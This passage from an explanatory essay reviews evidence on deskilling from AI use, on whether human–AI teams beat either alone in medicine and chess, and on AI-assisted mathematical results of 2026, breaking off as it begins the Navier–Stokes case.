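The students and programmers were learning something new, so their results bear on never-skilling. The main evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes. Critics have pointed out that the two sets of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The doctors also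 found about as many advanced growths as before, which would be odd if they had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI and 27.2 per cent after it. Less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while they had the AI. Allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found that this improvement ended when the AI was taken away.

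For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish-led finding by Budzyń and colleagues is equivalent to a fall in the odds of about 27 per cent, just outside that range, though the two studies counted different growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged only about 180 colonoscopies each with AI, so years of routine use could still do harm.

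Some evidence suggests that experts learn from AI when novices do not. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by David Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. Senior lawyers can presumably tell which of the AI's phrasings are worth copying. Trainees sometimes benefit too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, although they studied only six doctors.

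### Which human abilities survive

People who learned a skill before they had AI mostly seem to keep it, at least over the months researchers have followed them. People who are still learning a skill learn more when the AI explains and less when it does the exercise for them, and the second case seems more common outside the laboratory.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI, so keen learners could not skew the results by choosing better methods. In four of them, steering people towards doing more of the work themselves raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. The successful methods included withholding answers, requiring notes and having people follow a set sequence of prompts. In one of the other two experiments, written guidance made people paste fewer questions into the chatbot but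 left exam scores unchanged. Requiring learners to attempt a problem before seeing any help would fit these findings, though it would make a product less convenient than rivals without that rule.

Most of this research involved chatbots that answer one question at a time. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, because putting a question into words takes at least some thought about the problem. If Ana now hands over a day's work at once, she may get even less practice than the programmers who pasted in code.

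The blending argument can still hold if people lose many skills, since someone who can't remember phone numbers can still be useful alongside an AI. But they need to be able to notice when the AI is wrong and work out why, which is close to the ability that the pilots lost and the programmers who used AI failed to learn.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that unaided skill matters even if people always have AI with them, especially at the frontier of a field, where the tool is weakest. If AI were reliable enough for people to lose their skills safely, they would have little left to add to its work, which would undermine the case that people will blend with AI rather than be surpassed by it.

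As long as AI makes mistakes, someone has to be able to catch them. Most senior programmers and doctors working today trained without it. If their successors let AI do the training exercises, people's ability to correct it could decline from one generation to the next, even if no individual loses a skill.

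## When a person working with AI does better than the AI alone

Researchers call it augmentation when a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they do better than either one alone. Ana's model finds 90 of the 100 faults on its own. If Ana finds 60 on her own, then finding 85 together would be augmentation but not synergy, and finding 95 would be both.

Synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, shows that the person adds something, as the blending argument claims. Augmentation, where the pair only has to beat the person alone, can't show this, because anyone can achieve it by passing on a better AI's answers. Even synergy proves little about whether the partnership will last if the AI is worse than the person, since that AI hasn't overtaken them yet. The best evidence for a lasting partnership would be a pair that beats an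 AI that is itself better than the person.

### Correct and mistaken overrides

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out mathematically what synergy requires. It considers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a scan shows an injury. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer, which counts as the pair's.

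The pair gains on the AI whenever the AI is wrong and the final answer is right. It loses ground whenever the AI is right and the final answer is wrong. In every other case the two score the same. So:

pair's correct answers − AI's correct answers = (cases where the AI is wrong and the final answer right) − (cases where the AI is right and the final answer wrong)

Now assume that when the person and the AI agree, the final answer is the one they agreed on. The final answer then differs from the AI's only when the person disagreed with the AI and stuck to their own view, which is an override. An override is correct if the AI was wrong and mistaken if the AI was right. The equation becomes:

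pair's correct answers − AI's correct answers = correct overrides − mistaken overrides

If the AI is better than the person, a pair that beats the AI also beats the person. There is then synergy exactly when the person's correct overrides outnumber their mistaken ones, a condition that Campagner and colleagues call human correction. Even someone who is right 60 per cent of the time could improve on an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, as long as they overrule it only when they have good reason to. If the person is better than the AI, synergy depends on whether they switch to the AI's answer correctly more often than mistakenly.

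In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, 12 radiologists in Italy classified knee injuries from MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. Out of 1,548 decisions, the radiologists' first answers were right in 1,181 and the AI's in 1,242. The radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases. The AI was right in 238 of the 440 and wrong in 202, so the radiologists got 36 fewer correct answers than if they had accepted the AI's answer in all 440.

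The radiologists also changed their answer in 12 cases where the AI had agreed with them. Eleven of these changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one and one replaced a wrong answer with a right one, a net loss of 10 right answers. The pair therefore got 1,242 − 36 − 10 = 1,196 decisions right, or 77 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the radiologists alone and 80 per cent for the AI alone. There was slight augmentation but no synergy, and the radiologists would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

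This way of counting treats all mistakes as equally bad. A hospital might reasonably prefer a pair that makes more mistakes overall but misses fewer serious injuries.

### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of the seven medical studies they examined:

| What clinicians judged | Type of AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Pair | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides |
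|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
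| Growths in the bowel | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The AI alone was better than the clinicians in all four studies without synergy, while the clinicians were slightly better than the AI in the three with synergy. None of the seven therefore shows a person and an AI together beating an AI that is better than the person, which is the result that would matter most to the blending argument.

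Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". When an AI is much better than the people working with it, they can fail to improve on its results if they don't spot the unusual cases in which it is wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases. A formula might correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can predict that he probably won't go this week.

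In the four studies without synergy, clinicians kept their own answer in 68 to 87 per cent of their disagreements with the AI, and in most of those cases the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues suspect that a strong AI discourages people from stepping in, but their own counts suggest that clinicians overruled it too often.

The trap would exist even if a strong AI had no effect on people's confidence. When the AI is better than the person at yes-or-no questions, it must be right in most of their disagreements. A person who overrules it at random will therefore make the answers less accurate. To improve them, the person must be more likely to overrule the AI when they are right than when they are wrong, and how much more likely depends on how much better the AI is.

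Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, then out of 1,000 decisions, only the doctor will be right in about 80 and only the AI will be right in about 180. To do as well as the AI alone, the doctor must be 2.25 times as likely to keep their own answer when only they are right as when only the AI is. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the numbers become 8 and 198, and the doctor must be about 25 times as likely to keep their own answer when only they are right.

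The knee radiologists needed a ratio of about 1.3, but theirs was only 1.1. When the AI contradicted them, they kept 91 per cent of their right answers and 84 per cent of their wrong ones. In the study of bowel growths, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips with a real AI tool. When it contradicted them, they kept 64 per cent of their right answers and only 23 per cent of their wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.7. That would be high enough to improve on the AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, but far too low for the one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

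These endoscopists were better than their AI, so the pair had to beat the endoscopists alone to achieve synergy. The endoscopists switched to the AI's answer correctly 827 times and mistakenly 540 times. They also changed their answers in 418 cases where the AI had agreed with them, and these changes did more good than harm. The pair scored 3 points higher than the endoscopists alone and 7 points higher than the AI alone.

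The AI's lead over the clinicians may not be the only reason that four of the studies found no synergy. All four used a simulated AI, while both studies with a real AI found synergy. A real system may make mistakes on blurred images or odd angles, which a clinician can learn to recognise, but a simulated one does not necessarily make mistakes of that kind. The study of spinal X-rays, which had the largest gain, used only 12 images. Studies with real AI systems that are clearly better than the clinicians would settle the matter.

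### Results from 420 papers

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average. For the meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for peer-reviewed experiments on people working with generative AI and extracted the results. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results, or effect sizes, from 420 papers.

The experiments measured outcomes as different as diagnostic accuracy and story quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. It also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 marks, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 marks.

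On average, people working with AI beat people working alone by a g of 0.53, or about 5 marks on that test. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. In these, the average pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by a g of 0.35, or about 3.5 marks. Augmentation is therefore common, but the average pair falls short of synergy.

The same researchers found similar results in 2024, when they analysed 370 effect sizes from experiments that mostly used older, non-generative AI. Pairs then beat people alone by 0.64 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. Almost none of the studies appear in both analyses, so the new one is close to an independent replication. Comparing the two doesn't show that pairs have got worse, because the new shortfall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.52, a range that includes the earlier 0.23.

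In the experiments that tested the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together, pairs did much better than people alone when the AI was better than the person, but not when the person was better.

These averages test the blending argument less directly than they seem to. They compare the pair with whichever of the two did better alone, and that was sometimes the person, so a shortfall of 0.35 doesn't mean the pair did 0.35 worse than the AI. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair. If a person and an AI are equally good, luck will make one of them look better in any given experiment, and the pair is then compared with that one.

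The 171 effect sizes come from just 54 experiments, whose results varied widely. Leaving out the eight most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Even a reliable average would not rule out synergy in particular kinds of work.

The automated coding could also have missed papers or misread how an experiment worked. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an AI model from a different company checked another 30. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted results. Vaccaro and colleagues consider their own checks too small to show that the method is reliable.

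Peer-reviewed experiments take time to publish, so most of the AI systems in the analysis are weaker than the best ones available now. Such experiments also tend to use tasks that people can finish in one sitting. Over several weeks, a person might learn where an AI goes wrong and better judge when to overrule it, or might get bored and stop checking its work. Vaccaro and colleagues say their results do not settle how working with AI affects people in the long term.

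### Doctors, AI and both together

Medicine has some of the best comparisons of doctors, AI, and doctors using AI, because researchers can give all three the same cases and check their diagnoses. Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors work through written cases, and gave half the doctors access to GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that that comparison was only exploratory.

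One possible explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to get good answers from a chatbot. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tried to address this with a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on where they differed. In a trial with 70 doctors, those using ordinary reference sources scored 75 per cent. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent. The AI alone scored 90 per cent according to the paper's summary and 87 per cent according to its results section. Its lead over the doctors who used it could be due to chance, but there was no sign that doctors and AI together did better than the AI alone.

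Later models have not closed the gap. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses for each case. Those working alone included the right one in 37 per cent of cases, and those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 in 58 per cent. GPT-5 alone reached 77 per cent.

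The doctors with AI had first answered without it, so Bentegeac and colleagues could compare their answers before and after they saw GPT-5's suggestions. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. In another 69 cases the doctor was right at first and GPT-5 was wrong, and only one of those answers became wrong. The doctors resisted this bad advice mainly because they often rejected GPT-5's suggestions, even when they were right.

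*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is the newest trial to measure all three. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened in and showed possible diagnoses on screen. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 62 per cent of consultations without the assistant and 75 per cent with it.

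Doctors with the assistant did about as well as the assistant alone, but the estimate is so imprecise that either could be considerably better. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already far from the strongest model when the results came out in September 2026, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. The trial is good evidence that the assistant helps doctors with hard cases, but it provides very little evidence about whether the two together do better than either alone.

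Doctors sometimes beat AI in more realistic conditions. Written cases lack most of the irrelevant details and gaps in information that doctors deal with in a clinic. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models outperformed people in only a third of head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. If doctors are still ahead in ordinary practice, synergy should be easier to achieve there than in these trials.

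### Why people overrule the wrong answers

Doctors need a way to tell good advice from bad, and the clues they use can mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors with an AI that cited medical sources for its answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

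The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, while the pair was right in 608, so this is less of a success for the partnership than it looks. In 31 cases the doctors correctly kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, but in 67 they gave a wrong answer after the AI had given them the right one.

The doctors' choices depended heavily on whether they thought a cited source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right and the doctor initially wrong, doctors switched to the right answer 77 per cent of the time if they saw support and 34 per cent of the time if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the doctor initially right, doctors kept their right answer 92 per cent of the time if they saw no support, but only 35 per cent of the time if they did. The 35 per cent figure comes from just 23 decisions, but the results suggest that citations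 make people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is right.

Doctors may also give AI too little weight in general. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI help did not improve their performance on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, blamed "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists underweighted the AI's output. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not.

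In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed 8,723 judgements of chest X-rays and possible melanomas and found a similar shortfall. Clinicians estimated the probability of disease, and scored higher the closer their estimate was to the truth. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher on average than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone.

### Dividing the work

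Campagner and colleagues suggest having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they keep thinking for themselves. That may protect their skills, but it doesn't reliably produce synergy. All seven studies they examined already had people answer first, and in Everett and colleagues' trial the doctors who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task looks more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs that did this had better results than other pairs, measured against either the person alone or the better of the two. However, they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Pairs that divided the work could also still have done worse than the person or AI alone,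 but by less than other pairs did.

Still, there is good reason to expect some benefit from dividing the cases between AI and people, because a person who checks every answer may change right ones to wrong ones. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the X-rays it is confident about and leave the rest to radiologists, who would see its opinion only when they were unsure themselves. Radiologists could then no longer overrule the AI in the cases where it is most likely to be right. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, since nobody would catch its mistakes on the X-rays it reads alone.

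People and AI can also each supply something that the other can't. Khosravi and Huo cite a programming benchmark, designed to test collaboration, on which an AI agent alone solved 0.67 per cent of the tasks, people alone solved 19 per cent, and people working with the agent solved 31 per cent. That is clear synergy, but the AI could do almost none of the work by itself. The result shows that a weak AI can be very useful to a person, as Licklider expected. Whether a person can be as useful to a strong AI depends on whether people can still do the tasks it fails at.

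## What happened to human and computer teams in chess and Go

Chess players began using computers as partners in the 1990s and continued after the computers had become much better than they were. Their games show how a person's contribution changes as the machine improves.

*Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post from the ACS research group, divides the history of a field into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may start to help a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of both beat either alone. In the AI period, AI beats people, and what people add to a team is "negligible to negative".

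The post placed high-level organisational decisions in the human period, programming and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess and Go in the AI period. According to the post, some fields might never enter an AI period, and others might have a very short cyborg period or skip it. The cyborg period never ends if the partnership lasts, goes on for years if AI overtakes humans gradually, and hardly happens if AI overtakes them abruptly.

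A comment under the post adds a practical test: how to get the best result from $1,000 spent on a project. In the human period, all of it should go to people, and in the cyborg period, it should be split between people and AI. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, because moving even one dollar to people would make the result worse.

### Kasparov's experiment and the amateurs who won

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played six games of what he called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a chess program. The match ended 3–3, according to The Independent, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers. In 1999 Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format. Both players had a computer in these matches,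 so we can't tell from the results whether a team beats a computer alone.

Freestyle tournaments, which allowed any combination of people and machines, could test this. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs, won the best-known one in 2005. They were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated about 2500. They ran four chess programs, or engines, on three ordinary computers. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster who had computers and a strong human colleague, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported. Two entries from Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, had been eliminated earlier, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

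Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at directing their computers. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes him as saying that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a worse process.

Here a team beat an AI that was better than its human members, which did not happen in the medical studies. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that by 2003 he could only draw his matches against programs running on commercially available machines. The two amateurs on the team had no chance against such programs on their own, yet they apparently added something to the team's play. But this was a single tournament with a four-game final, and two years later an entry under the same name, ZackS, finished 54th out of 112 in a freestyle qualifying event.

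### When people stopped helping

An engine playing by itself on 32 processors came first in that 2007 event. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half the entrants let their engines play automatically, as did five of the ten who qualified for the final. We would expect roughly that result if human help made no difference, but the entrants had very unequal hardware and ten qualifiers is a small sample.

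The best direct evidence comes from a 2014 tournament in which 30 invited players chose before each round whether to play as a team with their computers or let an engine play alone. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who directed the event, reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) that after 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59 of their 96 games against lone engines.

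That gave the teams 56 per cent of the points. They played white, and so moved first, in more than half the games, and correcting for this reduces their share to about 54 per cent. Even if the two sides had been equally good, luck would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 wins to 13 about one time in ten. In 30 games against a private engine that ran on unusually powerful machines, the teams won four, lost four and drew the rest.

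Nickel wrote that people could still choose openings that led to promising long-term plans, compare the suggestions of different engines and pick out critical lines for deeper analysis. But they used up time and made operating mistakes, whereas a lone engine kept calculating while its opponent was thinking. Twenty of the teams' 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that the teams' advantage came mainly from exploiting good openings, and almost vanished when there was nothing in the opening to exploit.

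By 2017 the teams no longer had a clear lead. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, posted by Ozymandias, gives a participant's running tally of that year's big freestyle event. Among entrants with at least 15 games, two engines had the best performance ratings, at 2600 and 2594, followed by three teams at 2589, 2588 and 2587, but these differences are trivial. The tally covers an unfinished tournament, and its author adjusted some results by hand and found errors in the records of which entrants were teams.

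In games lasting a few hours, people probably added little to the engines by 2014 and nothing measurable by 2017. A cleaner test would compare an engine with and without a human partner on the same hardware. One commenter on *Cyborg Periods* guesses that spending a million dollars on more computing power would now improve a team's results more than its human member does.

### Correspondence chess

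People have the best chance to contribute in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. As engines improved, draws came to dominate its world championship finals. The figures below for finals up to the 32nd come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

| Final | Years | Share of games drawn |
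|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

Most of the decisive games in the 32nd final involved one player, who lost 13 times. Only 4 of the 120 games without him had a winner, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. In the 33rd, the only ten wins came because a former world champion died during the event. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that ten players who had drawn all their other games shared the title. By August 2026, a little over half the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them draws, according to the following year's report (Tani, 2026).

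Draws alone don't prove that people contribute nothing. Both sides are teams, so the draws show only that one team can rarely beat another. And if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as these results suggest, a team can't do better than an engine that already plays almost perfectly.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, argues that people still matter. His best example is a bishop move he prepared for a 2017 game against the reigning Russian correspondence champion. Engines rejected it even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a piece. When he had them analyse the position four moves later, they showed him winning, and he won the game. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, calls it a fantasy that anyone could draw against players like him by running Stockfish, a leading free engine, on a laptop.

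He was gloomier in another article from the same year, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), which places that 2017 win in a period that ended when engines began to use neural networks. He won the world title with 2 wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins resulted from a clerical error. In another game from the final, he manoeuvred for dozens of moves to force a weakness, abandoned the plan because it would take too long under the rules, and drew after 119 moves.

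Other insiders put the change earlier. ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024) says the human factor had been gone for "a decade plus" because of computers. In the same document, Marjan Šemrl, a former world champion, describes a routine of switching on the engine, walking the dog for a few hours and then copying out the engine's move.

Edwards's 2017 win suggests that a very hard-working player could still help after Šemrl thought the human factor had gone. The human contribution probably faded during the 2010s and had nearly disappeared by the early 2020s. This date is less certain than the one for freestyle chess because it is based on draw rates and players' own accounts, not on games between teams and lone engines. If the cyborg period in chess began in the 1990s, it lasted between 15 and 30 years.

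### Human players got better and still lost

People learned a great deal from computers even as engines overtook them. Kasparov observed that a child anywhere, even in a country with few chess coaches, could now have a top-level opponent at home. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at 15, and his record stood until 1991. By 2010 players had broken the record twenty times and lowered it to 12. Kasparov also credited databases of millions of games, so playing against software was only part of the cause.

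Researchers have measured the effect more directly in Go, a board game in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and other top players in 2017. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, then compared the two. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns.

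Scientific American reported that the quality of professional Go players' decisions had stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before, and did so earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones. Shin and colleagues found that after AlphaGo, new moves became associated with better decisions.

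The quality of play had been level for so long that the timing of the improvement makes AI the likely cause. However, there was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and the researchers say only that the programs "may have prompted" players to abandon traditional strategies. Some of the gain could also be memorisation, since a player who has learned the openings one program usually plays will score well when a similar program rates the moves.

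Chess players can also learn ideas that a program developed without human teaching. AlphaZero, a later program from the company that made AlphaGo, mastered chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that may go beyond what people already knew. They used example positions to teach these concepts to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving positions of this kind. The experiment was too small to show how much grandmasters in general would gain, but it does show that people can learn at least some of a superhuman program's chess concepts.

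The blending argument was therefore half right about these games. AI helped people improve through study, but the programs still overtook them through faster hardware, better methods and practice that no human could match. Go provides weaker evidence about teams than chess does, because *Cyborg Periods* says that Go had a cyborg period too but gives no results to show when it began or ended.

### How far games are a guide to other work

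Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has only one attempt, and its managers may disagree years later about whether they chose well. AI has much less to learn from in such cases, so people may be useful for longer. The discussion under *Cyborg Periods* also suggests that the change from one stage to the next may be more gradual in complex fields than it was in chess.

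Some valuable work does resemble a game. Programmers can run tests on software, and mathematicians can check formal proofs by computer, so the mathematics of 2026 is a good place to look for the same pattern. Unlike chess, though, mathematics has no equivalent of a draw, because mathematicians can always look for a deeper theorem. That leaves room for a person to improve on an AI's work, but also for the AI to get much further ahead.

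People also decide what a game is for, a role that doesn't depend on engines being bad at chess. Correspondence players were bored by so many draws, so the ICCF tested a tiebreak that awards points for predicting an opponent's replies. Every game in the test tournament finished by June 2024 was a draw, but the tiebreak gave the players something to compete over. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes another trial, which scores some draws higher than others.

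People could keep choosing goals in other fields even if AI did all the work better than they could. A client who tells an architect what kind of house to design has an essential role without being as good at architecture as the architect. Judging open-ended work, such as a design or a business plan, does take skill. If AI becomes better at that too, people will still be able to say what they want, but they will have little to add about how to get it.

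## Who did what in the AI-assisted mathematics of 2026

Mathematics allows the most direct comparison between AI and the brightest human minds. The best specialists had failed for decades to solve its famous open problems, and a computer can check a solution written in a language such as Lean. A Lean proof includes every step, and a program confirms that each one follows from those before it, so readers don't have to trust the AI or the company that built it.

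A checked proof doesn't show who was responsible for it, though. Somebody has to choose the problem, find the idea that makes it solvable, work the idea out, check the result and explain it. The table lists six results from 2026, roughly in order of how much people contributed.

| Result | What people did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| More zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line than anyone had proved (August) | A non-mathematician asked for something harder and sent encouragement | Found the result, proved it and wrote the paper |
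| The Jacobian conjecture is false (July) | Chose the problem | Found the counterexample |
| A fluid pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed (September) | Invented the general method, chose the problem and organised the search | Found and formalised the proof |
| Two standard assumptions about the speed of algorithms are false (October) | Simplified and strengthened the proof | Produced the first proof |
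| A fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force (November) | Worked alongside the AI | Did much of the work |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | Set the direction | Supplied many of the decisive steps |

### Results that needed little more than a request

The August result began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is that certain zeros of the zeta function (points where it equals zero) all lie on one vertical line, the critical line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

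Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. For a day and a half, Claude directed about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each took on part of the work. They tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Anthropic reports that Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on the critical line. Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent, but did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. It built a space of functions with a quadratic form, which assigns each function a number. These numbers are positive on a part of the space that corresponds to zeros on the line, and negative on a part that corresponds to zeros off it. By treating both parts together, Claude derived an inequality that limits how many zeros can be off the line.

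Claude built the proof by combining recent work by several mathematicians with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. It then searched 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result, and recommended that a human number theorist check the proof. Two Anthropic mathematicians did so and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined it. Still, Sumner contributed no mathematics, so this is a clear case of AI improving on the specialists' record without an expert's guidance.

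A mathematician chose the Jacobian conjecture as the problem to work on. Polynomial formulas can move every point in space to another point, and their Jacobian determinant measures how much they stretch or shrink space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can always move the points back.

Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, who gave it to Claude Fable 5 during the football World Cup final. The model found a counterexample, which several independent mathematicians have since verified, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely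 quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

In October, OpenAI released 377 such results, most of them from a single prompt, according to the summary of press coverage in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). An OpenAI paper from the same month proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no relevant zero lies further than some fixed distance from the critical line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the distance as 3/8 in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had previously known only that every such zero was less than 1/2 away.

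### Ten thousand agents and a human method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smoothly flowing fluid that obeys these equations can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The official problem statement allows a smooth outside force on the fluid. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the fluid can blow up under such a force.

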